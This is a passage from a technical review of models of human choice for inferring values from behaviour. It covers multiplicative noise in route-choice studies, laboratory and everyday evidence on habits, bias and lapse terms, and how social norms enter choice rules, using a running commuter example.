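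In 38,106 trips from Dutch household surveys, grouped by origin and destination, the standard deviation of reported travel times rose linearly with the average. A smaller study found the same pattern in 407 forecasts that 19 commuters between The Hague and Delft made of their own next trip. The forecasts are more relevant to a choice model, since people choose a route before they know how long it will take. The household data also include real variation in traffic and routes, so they are weaker evidence about errors of judgement.

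Smits and colleagues then compared twelve route-choice models, and new multiplicative ones did best. But they tested the models on simulated choices, generated from the properties they thought route choice should have. The new models can therefore approximate such behaviour, but the comparison doesn't replicate the Danish result on real choices.

They also consider both kinds of invariance unrealistic. An extra hour of shared motorway probably makes a ten-minute difference seem smaller, but perhaps not as much as the power rule predicts. Their new models remove the stretch that routes share before comparing the rest. That works for roads on a map, but it is harder to say what cycling and driving to work have in common.

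Fosgerau and Bierlaire mention a more general option, a Box-Cox transform, which replaces the logarithm of cost with (C^θ − 1)/θ. The noise is additive at θ = 1 and becomes multiplicative as θ approaches 0, so researchers could estimate θ from the data. Fosgerau and Bierlaire did not pursue this, partly because the model loses the scale invariance they wanted when θ is between 0 and 1.

The support from psychology is weaker. Heitzig and Potham (2025) cite Baum's 1974 work on the matching law, under which animals divide their responses between two food sources in proportion to what each has yielded. Exact matching is the power rule with κ = 1, and "undermatching", one of the deviations Baum studied, corresponds to κ below 1, whereas Fosgerau and Bierlaire's estimates of κ for the Danish train and Swiss rail surveys range from about 5 to 12. Matching and the choices in these surveys may have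 different causes, even if the same formula describes both.

### Signs, zeros and later choices

The power rule works only if values are all positive or all negative. Fosgerau and Bierlaire could assume this because longer and more expensive trips are always worse. A general reward function covers both good and bad things, and an observer still inferring it may not know in advance whether an action's value is positive or negative. For example, a ride to work could have positive value in sunshine but negative value in sleet.

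The power rule also needs a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to every reward can change the choice probabilities. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step adds 1 to each of the commuter's Q values, which lowers the probability of cycling from 0.65 to 0.46 (first table). Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often treat such a constant as harmless, because it leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends. Under the power rule, the observer would need an independent reason for choosing one zero over another.

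An action worth zero gets zero probability for any κ above 0, so observing the human take such an action even once rules out the true reward function, as it did under perfect rationality. Heitzig and Potham have a related problem with the power rule they use for an AI system's own choices. They consider adding a small constant before taking powers, but the rule is then no longer exactly scale-invariant.

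A proposed alternative is softmax with each value divided by the gap between the best and worst options. Rescaling all the values or adding a constant to them then leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but this would make a poor model of people. With only two options, the better one always gets the same probability, however large its advantage, so an observer could infer from choices which option the person prefers but not how strongly. Adding one terrible option would also widen the gap and make the choice among the others nearly random.

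Sequences of choices need a different Bellman equation, because the log-sum-exp term in the soft version comes from additive noise. Fosgerau and Bierlaire derive the expected value of the best option for costs. The counterpart for positive values, if the errors average 1 and κ is above 1, is

(Σ Q(b)^κ)^(1/κ)

For the commuter at κ = 3 this is 0.93, compared with 0.88 under softmax at β = 5. If the noise is error rather than private information, the figure is 0.71. Multiplicative noise also makes it harder to calculate how much a change in the options benefits people, because the simple formula economists use with softmax no longer holds and the replacement generally requires numerical integration.

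### When values are probabilities of success

The power rule is most natural when each value is the probability of reaching a goal, because such values are never negative and their zero is not arbitrary. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines a person's ability to reach a goal as a discounted probability, which equals 1 when the person has reached the goal and 0 only when they have no chance of reaching it.

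Suppose the commuter's only goal is to attend a morning meeting, and the chances of arriving on time are 0.8 by bicycle, 0.6 by bus and 0.4 by car. The commuter then learns that the meeting has a 50% chance of being cancelled. This halves the chance of attending by each mode, but cycling is still twice as likely to succeed as driving. The power rule keeps the choice probabilities at 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08, while softmax at β = 5 changes its probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

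In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham require the AI system to have this kind of invariance, so an uncertainty that reduces everyone's chances by the same factor should not change what the system does. The 2026 paper applies softmax to logarithmic values, which amounts to the same rule. A delay that discounts all human goals equally then subtracts the same amount from every logarithmic value, so the odds between the system's actions don't change. Heitzig and Potham want this property so that the system still avoids disempowering people in the distant future. This is a reason to design an AI system this way, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. A commuter, for example, might reasonably give less thought to the journey when the meeting will probably be cancelled.

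Even probabilities leave some choice about where zero lies, because it can mean no chance of success or no chance of failure. If two routes have a 99% and a 98% chance of arriving on time, the power rule at κ = 3, applied to the chances of success, gives the better route a probability of only 51%. Applied in its mirrored form to the chances of failure, 1% and 2%, it gives 89%. An observer using the rule therefore has to know whether the commuter is thinking about arriving on time or about being late.

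## Habits and fixed leanings towards particular actions

Softmax choice and the power rule both describe a commuter who compares the options every morning, even if badly. After ten years of driving, the commuter may see the car keys by the door and pick them up without comparing anything. *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007) describes how people gradually come to associate a response with the setting in which they usually make it. The setting then triggers the response without a goal in between. Habits change little when a person's goals change or when the person occasionally does something else.

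### The outcome-devaluation test

To tell a habit from a preference, researchers make the result of the action worthless and see whether the person carries on.

Adams and Dickinson developed this test with rats. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then paired the food with illness while the lever was absent. When the lever was returned, moderately trained rats did not press it, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. Experimenters deliver no food during this last stage because the rats could otherwise learn that pressing now leads to something unpleasant.

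De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that a loss of value should directly reduce an action only if the animal knows that the action produces the outcome and takes into account what the outcome is worth now. If the action persists, at least one of these conditions is not met, and researchers call the action a habit. This definition is weak because it identifies habits only by the absence of one of these conditions. A person who has forgotten which action leads to which outcome, or who never understood that the outcome had lost its value, may also persist with an action, and it would be classed as a habit.

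For the commuter, the equivalent of the spoiled food might be a parking charge. Suppose driving was worth 0.9 when parking at the office was free, and a new charge has cut it to the 0.4 of the running example. If the commuter has read the email about the charge and still drives as readily the next morning, the driving is a habit by this test.

### Habits as cached values

One formal account comes from reinforcement learning. A model-free learner keeps a running estimate of how well each action has turned out in each situation, without any representation of why. After the learner takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*, the estimate changes as follows:

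Q_MF(s, a) ← Q_MF(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q_MF(s′, a′) − Q_MF(s, a)]

The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between how things turned out and what the learner expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The result is called a cached value because the learner stores it and looks it up when needed. A model-based learner instead knows where each action leads and recalculates Q from the Bellman equation, which takes more computation but lets it respond immediately to new information.

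Applying softmax to the cached values gives a habit policy:

π0(a | s) = exp(βQ_MF(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ_MF(s, b))

In this example, each morning is a separate choice, so the term for the next state drops out. The commuter's cached values are 0.9 for driving, 0.8 for cycling and 0.6 for the bus. On the first morning of the parking charge, this habit policy at β = 5 gives driving a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.09 under softmax with the up-to-date values. The email doesn't change the cached value of driving, but paying the charge lowers it. With α = 0.1, it falls to 0.85 after one charged trip, 0.81 after two and 0.76 after three, which is below the 0.8 for cycling.

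A habit of this kind is evidence of what an action used to be worth to a person. An observer who sees the commuter drive on the first morning of the charge can conclude that driving used to be worth a lot to the commuter, but not that it still is.

The cached-value account explains why the overtrained rats kept pressing the lever, since they never experienced a press followed by bad food. But *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) objects that model-free learning depends entirely on the rewards that follow an action, whereas habits are supposed to be independent of outcomes.

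### Habits as traces of repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, propose that taking an action strengthens the habit directly, whatever the result. Let *H(s, a)* be the strength of the habit of taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each choice, every strength in that situation changes by the rule

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α_H · [I(a) − H(s, a)]

where I(a) is 1 for the action the person just took and 0 for all the others. No reward appears anywhere in the rule. If the strengths start out adding up to 1 they always will, so they can serve directly as the habit policy:

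π0(a | s) = H(s, a)

This is the share of past occasions on which the person took each action, with recent occasions counting for more.

How fast such a habit forms depends heavily on α_H. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) uses α_H = 0.04 in its simulations and notes that Miller and colleagues used much smaller values, such as 0.001. A commuter who starts with equal strengths and drives every day reaches a driving strength of 0.71 after 20 mornings at the faster rate. At the slower rate, it reaches only 0.48 after a working year of 240 mornings and 0.94 after ten years.

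The parking charge does not affect these strengths, which change only when the commuter behaves differently. At the faster rate, a commuter who had driven for 100 mornings would have to cycle for 17 in a row before cycling became the stronger habit.

A process with no record of rewards can still produce useful habits. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, explains that the trace records every action, including the deliberate ones, so if someone keeps choosing an action for good reasons, the habit comes to match. In their simulation, one action is rewarded half the time and the other never is, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part of the model soon learns about the swap, but the habit favours the old action for much longer, until the new one has become the usual choice.

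*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) describes a related model that learns a default policy from the probabilities behind each choice instead of the action taken. If the commuter drove one morning, the default would move towards their softmax probabilities for all three options, not just towards driving.

On the repetition account, a driving habit directly shows only that the commuter drove in the past. It reflects their values indirectly, through any deliberate choices that started it. If they began driving because a broken ankle kept them off the bicycle for a winter, the habit is very weak evidence of what they want.

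### Evidence from repeated mistakes

The cached-value and repetition accounts make opposite predictions about errors. Each time someone tries a wrong answer and learns that it is wrong, the answer's cached value should fall, but its repetition trace should grow stronger. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested this with seven datasets covering 594 people.

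In six of the datasets, people learned which of three keys went with each picture in a set of two to six, and got truthful feedback after every press. People can hold the answers for two or three pictures in working memory, so Collins looked at the larger sets to study the slower learning process. If people learn from negative feedback, their errors should mostly involve whichever of a picture's two wrong keys they have tried less often.

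People showed this pattern with small sets, but with six pictures it disappeared in four of the five datasets that included sets of that size. In two of the datasets, errors made late in learning with large sets tended to involve the wrong key that people had already pressed more often. Models that combined working memory with cached values could not reproduce these errors, even when Collins let the cached values ignore negative feedback. The best-fitting model combined working memory with a trace that grew stronger after wrong answers as well as right ones. The same type of model also fit best in the seventh dataset, in which the correct key earned positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time.

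Collins also showed why researchers could mistake a repetition trace for a cached value. In a simulated choice between two options, the trace alone performed at chance. But when a simple memory of the latest outcomes guided some of the choices, the trace came to favour the better option, much as a cached value would. The two accounts would therefore fit most simple experiments about equally well.

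This is good evidence against cached values as the slow process in this task, but these "habits" form within minutes. A model with all three processes also reproduced the errors, though it fitted worse than the best model, and Collins accepts that cached values may contribute more in other tasks. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) built neural networks into models of reward learning and fitted them to a large set of human choices. Successful models needed flexible memories of past events, which casts doubt on models that only make small updates to a single estimate of reward.

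### The two-step task

Much of the earlier evidence for cached values in people comes from the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A person first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to place X on 70% of trials and place Y on the other 30%, while option B does the reverse. At each place the person makes another choice, which may earn a reward, and the chances of reward drift slowly throughout the experiment.

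The informative trials are those on which someone chooses A, lands at Y through the less common route and earns a reward there. A model-free learner has just seen A followed by a reward, so it tends to choose A again. A model-based learner knows that B is the more reliable way to reach Y, so it tends to switch. Daw and colleagues combined the two with a hybrid weight *w*:

Q(a) = w · Q_MB(a) + (1 − w) · Q_MF(a)

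Suppose every value starts at 0.5, and the reward raises both the value of Y and the cached value of A to 0.75. The model-based values are then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 for A and 0.675 for B, while the cached values are 0.75 and 0.5. Daw and colleagues' 17 participants had a median *w* of 0.39, which gives combined values of 0.68 for A and 0.57 for B. The person would therefore tend to repeat A, but less strongly than a purely model-free learner would.

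Feher da Silva and Hare challenged this interpretation in 2020. People who misunderstand the task may plan carefully with a mistaken idea of how it works, and fitting the hybrid model to their choices can wrongly indicate a mixture of planning and model-free learning. The researchers gave participants much fuller instructions in the form of a story. In one version, magic carpets flew to one of two mountains, and the wind sometimes blew them to the other. The participants' choices then looked almost entirely model-based.

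The challenge doesn't rule out model-free learning in general. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) reports evidence for it from a variant of the task designed to exclude another explanation, that people plan whole sequences of actions and carry them out without reconsidering. People in that experiment appeared to use both model-free learning and action sequences. The hybrid weight *w* is still a poor measure of habit, because it estimates how much people use their knowledge of which option leads where. A person could score low on it without having any action that would persist after its outcome was devalued, so an observer should not take 1 − *w* as an estimate of the habit weight ν.

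### Attempts to create habits in the laboratory

If repetition creates habits, people should fail the devaluation test more often after more practice. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found this result. Their participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The 16 people with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while the 15 with three days of training kept pressing for it.

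De Wit and colleagues failed in all five attempts to produce a similar effect. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the wrist that was still connected. The amount of practice made no significant difference to this gap (p = 0.19).

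In the next experiment, 72 people practised avoiding loud noises for 4, 48 or 96 trials with each signal. Responses to the harmless signal fell by 79%, and the people with the most practice adjusted as well as those with the least. In a third experiment, a fast-paced game for coins, habits were no stronger after 160 repetitions than after 32. The final two experiments were attempts to repeat the snack experiment.

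Two other teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also repeated the snack experiment and found that the amount of training had no effect. But most people in both groups kept pressing for the snack they had eaten their fill of. Both teams suggested that the task creates habits so readily that a single day of training is enough.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation: the snack had not lost its value. Participants knew they would not have to eat it on the spot, and some may have wanted it for later. In the team's own version, 107 students earned gold bars and diamonds that counted towards a cash payment, and then learned that one of the two would now cost them money. Three days of training again had the same effect as one, but this time most people cut back on the response that lost money. Those who carried on tended to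 have given ratings suggesting that they had missed or misunderstood the announcement. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's teams and found that persistence there, too, depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

This explanation is more convincing than the idea that habits reach full strength in a day. It also matters for anyone inferring values, because the researchers had assumed that participants no longer wanted the snack, so the purposeful behaviour of those who still did looked like habit.

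Changing the test may not help. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) examined a procedure in which the response starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it, and this did not reveal trained habits either. The laboratory may be a bad place to form habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports a task that did produce them, but notes that everyday habits take weeks or months to form in familiar surroundings, while most experiments compress the practice into a short period in an unfamiliar room.

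### Habits under time pressure

People may also form habits in these experiments but override them, because most devaluation tests leave plenty of time to think. Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019. People learned to press a particular key for each of four symbols, and some practised for days. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. People had to press a key in time with the last of a series of tones, and the experimenters controlled how long they had to prepare by varying how long before that tone the symbol appeared. After long practice, people often pressed the old key when they had to respond quickly. As Vázquez-Millán and colleagues note, the same people responded according to their goals when they had longer to prepare.

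*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) found a similar pattern when people switched between two sets of learned responses. Heavily trained people favoured their most practised responses more than moderately trained people did, but mainly when they responded within about half a second to a second. The difference had largely disappeared by 2.5 to 3 seconds. General fatigue or weak self-control is an unlikely explanation, since either should also have affected the slower responses.

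Other experiments support the repetition account of what people learn. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) modelled habits as sequences of actions and found that their strength depended on how many times the person had carried out the sequence, not on reward. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) likewise describes a bias towards repeated behaviour that does not depend directly on past rewards and weakens the influence of goals as repetitions add up.

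Zhang and colleagues' model suggests why speed matters. In their model, a preference for each action builds up until one crosses a threshold and that action is chosen. Considering goals raises the preferences, and habit sets the level they start from. A strongly habitual action starts close to the threshold, so it can be chosen before the person has thought much about the alternatives. With the same settings, simulated animals were still sensitive to devaluation after 40 training trials but much less sensitive after 240.

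If the same holds outside the laboratory, the commuter's habit weight ν varies with how much time they have, and their choices when running late are weaker evidence of what they want than their choices when early. But the experiments involve differences of a second or two, so they don't show that a commuter with ten spare minutes will use them to reconsider taking the car.

### How common habits are in daily life

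Researchers have estimated how common everyday habits are by interrupting people and asking what they are doing. In a 2002 diary study, Wood, Quinn and Kashy classed about 43% of reported actions as habitual because people performed them almost daily and usually in the same context.

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in the UK and Australia to report their current behaviour six times a day for a week. They distinguished between habit triggering the decision to do something, such as taking the car, and habit helping a person carry out the action smoothly, such as changing gear without thinking. Habit triggered 65% of the reported behaviours and helped people carry out 88%. It was more likely to trigger exercise than other activities, but less likely to help people carry it out.

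The habit policy π0 concerns the choice of action, so the 65% is the relevant figure. It is weak grounds for setting ν = 0.65, however, because it is an average over all kinds of activity and relies on people's own reports of a process that is supposed to need little awareness.

The participants also said that 76% of their behaviours were in line with their intentions. At most 24% of behaviours were therefore triggered by habit and out of line with intentions, and at least 41% were triggered by habit and in line with them. Most everyday habits apparently lead people to do what they meant to do. This helps to reconcile the high figures from phone surveys with the failures in the laboratory, because the devaluation test detects a habit only when it conflicts with a goal. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, observes that although laboratory animals' habits markedly persist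 against their goals, people's real-world habits do not reliably do so.

Conflicts do arise when circumstances change. Gershman and colleagues cite research in which people walked through a virtual maze nine times, after which most of them overlooked half of the shortcuts that had opened. To test whether observers expect this, Gershman and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 264 people watched a character take the same route between home and work either twice or eight times, then predicted what the character would do when a shortcut opened. The share predicting that the character would take the shortcut was 94% after two trips and 86% after eight.

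The experimenters told a second group of 51 people that a man called Bob might have formed a habit, then asked how likely he was to stick to his usual route. Their estimates rose with the number of days he had commuted but levelled off at around one half, even for 100 days. People evidently have an intuitive theory of habit, but they seem to give habit too little weight. An AI system that learned to interpret behaviour from human judgements might do the same.

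### Bias terms

Some leanings operate while the person is comparing the options. A bias term adds a fixed amount to an action's score in the choice rule:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a) + b(a))

A bias of *b* multiplies the odds of an action by exp(b). Only differences between biases matter, so modellers usually set one to zero. Economists who study travel choices routinely include a constant for each mode of transport, which captures any steady attraction or aversion that the measured features of the trip leave out.

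At β = 5, the commuter drives on half of all mornings if the bias towards the car is 2.3, and on 90% of them if it is 4.5. A bias of 2.3 has the same effect on this one choice as raising the value of driving by 2.3/5 = 0.46, so an observer could easily mistake it for a preference. But a commuter who really valued driving that much more would also pay for a parking permit or move to a house with a garage, and a bias in the choice rule gives them no reason to do either.

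A bias also loses influence as the stakes rise. If all three Q values double, a person with the same bias of 2.3 drives on only 14% of mornings instead of 50%. A habit that takes over before the person compares the options would not weaken this way.

Biases can depend on the situation as well as the action. Guitart-Masip and colleagues demonstrated this in 2012 with a task in which each of four pictures called for a different combination of behaviour and purpose: press a button to win money, press to avoid losing it, hold back to win, or hold back to avoid losing. People had particular trouble learning to hold back in order to win. Guitart-Masip and colleagues explained the results with two additions to the score for pressing. In the notation used here, the log odds of pressing rather than holding back are

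β[Q(press) − Q(hold back)] + b + ωV(s)

The constant *b* is a general leaning towards action. *V(s)* is the value the person has learned to expect from the picture, positive if it signals a possible win and negative if it signals a possible loss. The weight ω sets how strongly that expectation affects action. People tend to act when they expect a win and hold back when they expect a loss, even when the opposite would earn more. Psychologists call this a Pavlovian bias, because it resembles the reflexes that Pavlov's dogs showed towards signals of food.

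Miller and colleagues note that psychologists have classed habits as examples of "System 1", which is fast and automatic, as opposed to the slow deliberation of "System 2". People apply the System 1 label loosely to cached values, repetition traces and Pavlovian biases, which respond differently to the same event. Paying the parking charge gradually lowers the cached value of driving but doesn't change the repetition trace. If the commuter comes to associate the office car park with losing money, a Pavlovian bias could make them hesitate at the entrance. A model needs either a habit policy or a bias term, and saying that the commuter drove "on System 1" doesn't specify which.

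### Repeating the last choice

People also tend to repeat whatever they did most recently. Modellers represent this with a bias term that moves from one action to another:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a) + κ · I(a = last action))

Here κ is the strength of the tendency, not the exponent from the power rule. If α_H is 1, the repetition trace *H* records only the latest action, and adding κ*H* to the score gives exactly this formula. Collins's models include both the trace and the repetition bias. The trace is specific to each picture, while the bias favours the last key pressed whatever the picture. Including the bias improved the fit across datasets.

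With β = 5 and κ = 1, the commuter's probability of driving is 0.21 the morning after driving and 0.04 the morning after cycling. Over many mornings, this tendency to repeat the last choice lowers the share of mornings spent driving from 9% to about 5.5%, because the commuter cycles most often to begin with and therefore repeats cycling most often. Such a tendency strengthens whatever a person already favours. It can't explain why somebody drives nearly every day when driving is their worst option, unless something else, such as free parking, once made driving the usual choice and κ is large enough to keep it going.

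### Lapses

Sometimes a person isn't attending to the choice at all, and presses the wrong key or boards the wrong bus. Modellers add such lapses with a separate mixture term:

P(a | s) = (1 − ε) · softmax(a) + ε/n

With probability ε the person picks uniformly at random from the *n* options, and otherwise they follow softmax, including any bias terms. Every option therefore has a probability of at least ε/n, however bad it is. Bias terms alone can't produce this minimum. Adding the same bias to every option doesn't change the probabilities, and with any fixed set of biases, an option's probability still shrinks towards zero as the option gets worse.

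A lower β would also produce more mistakes, but softmax mistakes are mostly small, while a lapse is as likely to land on the worst option as on the second best. At β = 10 the commuter drives on 1.6% of mornings and takes the bus, a much smaller mistake, on 12%. At β = 20 with a lapse rate of 6%, they drive on 2.0% and take the bus on 3.7%. Collins fixed β at a high value and let ε account for the remaining noise. She also tried a version in which people who lapsed fell back on a favourite key instead of choosing at random, but it did not fit any better.

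Even a small lapse rate makes an isolated slip much less misleading to an observer inferring values. At β = 20, a single morning of driving favours the rival reward function, which swaps the values of cycling and driving, by almost 3,000 to 1. A 6% lapse rate reduces this to 46 to 1. But lapses on different mornings are independent in this model, so five mornings of driving would still favour the rival by more than 200 million to 1.

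## Social norms and social pressure in the choice rule

None of the components so far takes other people into account. Suppose the commuter works in an office where everyone drives, and colleagues comment when anyone arrives by bicycle. Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, classify explanations of norm compliance by which variable in a reinforcement learning model the norm would change. The same approach suggests five places where a norm could enter the human policy. It could shape the habit policy, inform the commuter's beliefs about what others will do, add a pressure term to the choice score, form part of the reward, or remove an action from consideration. Any of these could explain why the commuter drives on an ordinary morning, but they predict different behaviour when circumstances change.

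| Where the norm enters | Nobody is watching | The norm changes | Complying becomes costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit policy | No effect | Behaviour lags until the habit fades | Habitual choices don't respond at first |
| Beliefs about others | No effect, unless others act differently when unobserved | Behaviour changes as soon as expectations do | The person weighs the cost like any other |
| Pressure term | Compliance falls if the pressure comes from others' approval | Behaviour changes once the person notices | Compliance falls gradually |
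| Part of the reward | Compliance continues if the person values complying for its own sake | Depends on whether the person values fitting in or the behaviour itself | Compliance falls gradually, and the person plans ahead to avoid the conflict |
| Removed options | No effect | Behaviour changes once the person considers the option again | No effect, however high the cost |

### Norms as habits

A new employee may drive to work for the first few months to fit in. After enough trips this becomes a habit, and the employee drives without thinking about colleagues. If they move to an office where most people cycle, they will keep driving until the habit fades.

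If compliance is often habitual, people should comply more when they have little time to think. Researchers have tested this in games where people share money. Morris and Cushman describe the results for generosity as mixed: hurried or distracted people gave more in some experiments, about the same in others, and in rare cases less. They also note that such studies often did not vary whether a norm was present, so hurried people who give more may be following a norm automatically, or they may simply be kinder when hurried.

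### Norms as expectations about other people

The value of an action often depends on what other people do. Let μ(o | s) be the probability the commuter assigns to other people doing *o* in state *s*. The action value is then an average over those possibilities:

Q(s, a) = Σ μ(o | s) · [r(s, a, o) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Suppose cycling is worth 0.9 when drivers give way at a dangerous junction and 0.3 when they don't. If the commuter expects drivers to give way five times out of six, cycling is worth 0.8, as in the running example. If the commuter comes to expect drivers to give way only half the time, cycling is worth 0.6, and at β = 5 the probability of cycling falls from 0.67 to 0.42. An observer who ignored beliefs would conclude that the commuter liked cycling less, when only their expectations of drivers had changed.

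### The pressure term

A pressure term leaves the Q values alone and adds *n(a)* to the score:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a) + n(a))

With β = 5 and a pressure of 1 towards driving, the scores are 4 for cycling, 3 for the bus and 2 + 1 = 3 for driving. The probabilities are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, compared with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 without the pressure. The probability of driving more than doubles, though the commuter still cycles on most mornings. The formula is the same as for a bias term, but *n(a)* changes with other people's behaviour or opinions.

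### How conformity can produce several stable outcomes

The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf worked out what happens when everyone in a group responds to everyone else. In the basic model of their *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001), each person chooses between two options, coded as ω = +1 and ω = −1, and takes the one with the higher total:

V(ω) = hω + Jωm + ε(ω)

Here *h* is the person's private leaning towards the +1 option, *m* is the average choice they expect from the others, and *J* is the strength of the pull towards the majority. The noise ε(ω) is the same as in McFadden's model, so the result is softmax choice:

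P(ω) = exp(β(hω + Jωm)) / [exp(β(h + Jm)) + exp(−β(h + Jm))]

The average choice is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which simplifies to tanh(β(h + Jm)). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to +1. If everyone has the same leaning and the same expectation, the expectation turns out to be correct only when

m = tanh(β(h + Jm))

When *h* is 0 and βJ is at most 1, the only solution is an even split, m = 0. When βJ is above 1, the curve is steep enough in the middle to give three solutions. At βJ = 1.5 they are 0, +0.86 and −0.86, and in both nonzero solutions 93% of people choose the same option. The even split is now unstable, because a slight majority for either option attracts more people to it. A private leaning (a nonzero *h*) favours one of the lopsided outcomes, and a large enough leaning eliminates the other.

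Brock and Durlauf also modelled people who dislike deviating from the average by replacing Jωm with the penalty −(J/2)(ω − m)². Because ω² is always 1, this penalty equals Jωm minus an amount that is the same for both options, so the two versions predict the same choices. An observer therefore can't tell from people's choices whether they enjoy being in the majority or dislike standing out.

*Multinomial Choice with Social Interactions*, by Brock and Durlauf, extends the model to more than two options. For the commuter's office, let n(a) = J · p(a), where *p(a)* is the share of colleagues who choose *a*, and *J* now measures the pull in the same units as the choice score. Suppose all the colleagues have the commuter's Q values and β = 5.

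At J = 1, a commuter whose colleagues all drive faces a pressure of 1 and drives on 21% of mornings. But the colleagues would respond in the same way, so universal driving can't last. The office settles at about 79% cycling, 15% taking the bus and 5% driving. At J = 6 there are three stable outcomes: nearly everyone cycles, 99% take the bus, or 97% drive. In the last case an observer who took the choices at face value would conclude that these people love their cars, although each of them privately ranks driving last. (An office where everyone drives may also have free parking and no bicycle racks, which would produce the same pattern without any social influence.)

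Such an office can change quickly. At *J* = 6, driving is stable only while at least about three quarters of people drive. If the share falls below that, the rest switch to cycling too. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Centola and colleagues in which a minority with a different convention won over the whole group once it grew beyond about 25%. The match between the two thresholds is a coincidence, since the model's tipping point depends on *J*, but the experiment supports the idea that such thresholds exist.

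### Measuring a norm and its weight

A pressure term explains little if the only evidence for the norm is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measured norms separately from behaviour. They described a situation to 199 people, who rated every possible action on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. People earned a bonus of $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common one in their session, so they had an incentive to report what others would consider appropriate instead of their own opinion. The average rating of an action *a*, on a scale from −1 to +1, is the norm *N(a)*.

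The situations were two versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and can give some away. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the dictator can give money or take it. Both versions allow the same final divisions, but people rated most of the selfish ones as less appropriate when they involved taking money.

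| Final amounts (dictator, recipient) | Rating in standard version | Rating in bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Another 106 people each played one version as dictators with real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% chose an equal split in the standard version and 37% in the bully version. A theory in which people care only about how much each person ends up with can't explain this difference.

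Krupka and Weber fitted a softmax model to these choices. With *M(a)* for the money the dictator ends up with and λ for the weight of the norm, it is

P(a) ∝ exp(βM(a) + λN(a))

They estimated β = 0.656 per dollar and λ = 1.858. Moving from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one adds 2λ to the score, as much as an extra $5.66 would (2 × 1.858 / 0.656).

The fitted model puts the odds of keeping everything rather than splitting equally at 1.2 to 1 in the standard version and 0.9 to 1 in the bully version. In the actual data, 16 people kept everything and 8 split equally in the standard version, compared with 16 and 18 in the bully version. The model therefore predicts the bully version almost exactly but underestimates the odds of keeping everything in the standard version, which were 2 to 1.

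Krupka and Weber also collected ratings for two earlier experiments and fitted the model to their data. The estimated willingness to pay to follow the norm was $5.68 in one, $2.67 in the other, and $4.95 when they pooled all three datasets. They call it fairly constant at roughly $5. The lowest estimate is well below that, though it came from only 70 people.

The method works only if people use the norm to guess each other's answers. Fallucchi and Nosenzo, in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, point out that people might coordinate on some other conspicuous answer. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that ratings did not depend on whether the rater was a dictator, a recipient or a bystander. This offers some reassurance, because self-serving ratings would probably have varied with the role.

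### Rules that nobody enforces

In Krupka and Weber's dictator game, participants divided the money alone in a hallway and the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, yet the norm still had a substantial weight in their choices. This suggests that the norm didn't work only through other people's approval.

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) also removed the recipient. Participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. According to the instructions, the rule was to wait for green, but people would earn the most by moving as fast as possible. Participants acted alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty.

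Of 4,970 people who did the basic task, 70% waited. Another 2,762 people first answered questions about how waiting would affect their earnings, and 58% of them waited. The rate was 60% both in an abstract version without a traffic light and in a laboratory test with 103 students. Following the rule cost people about 48% of their possible earnings.

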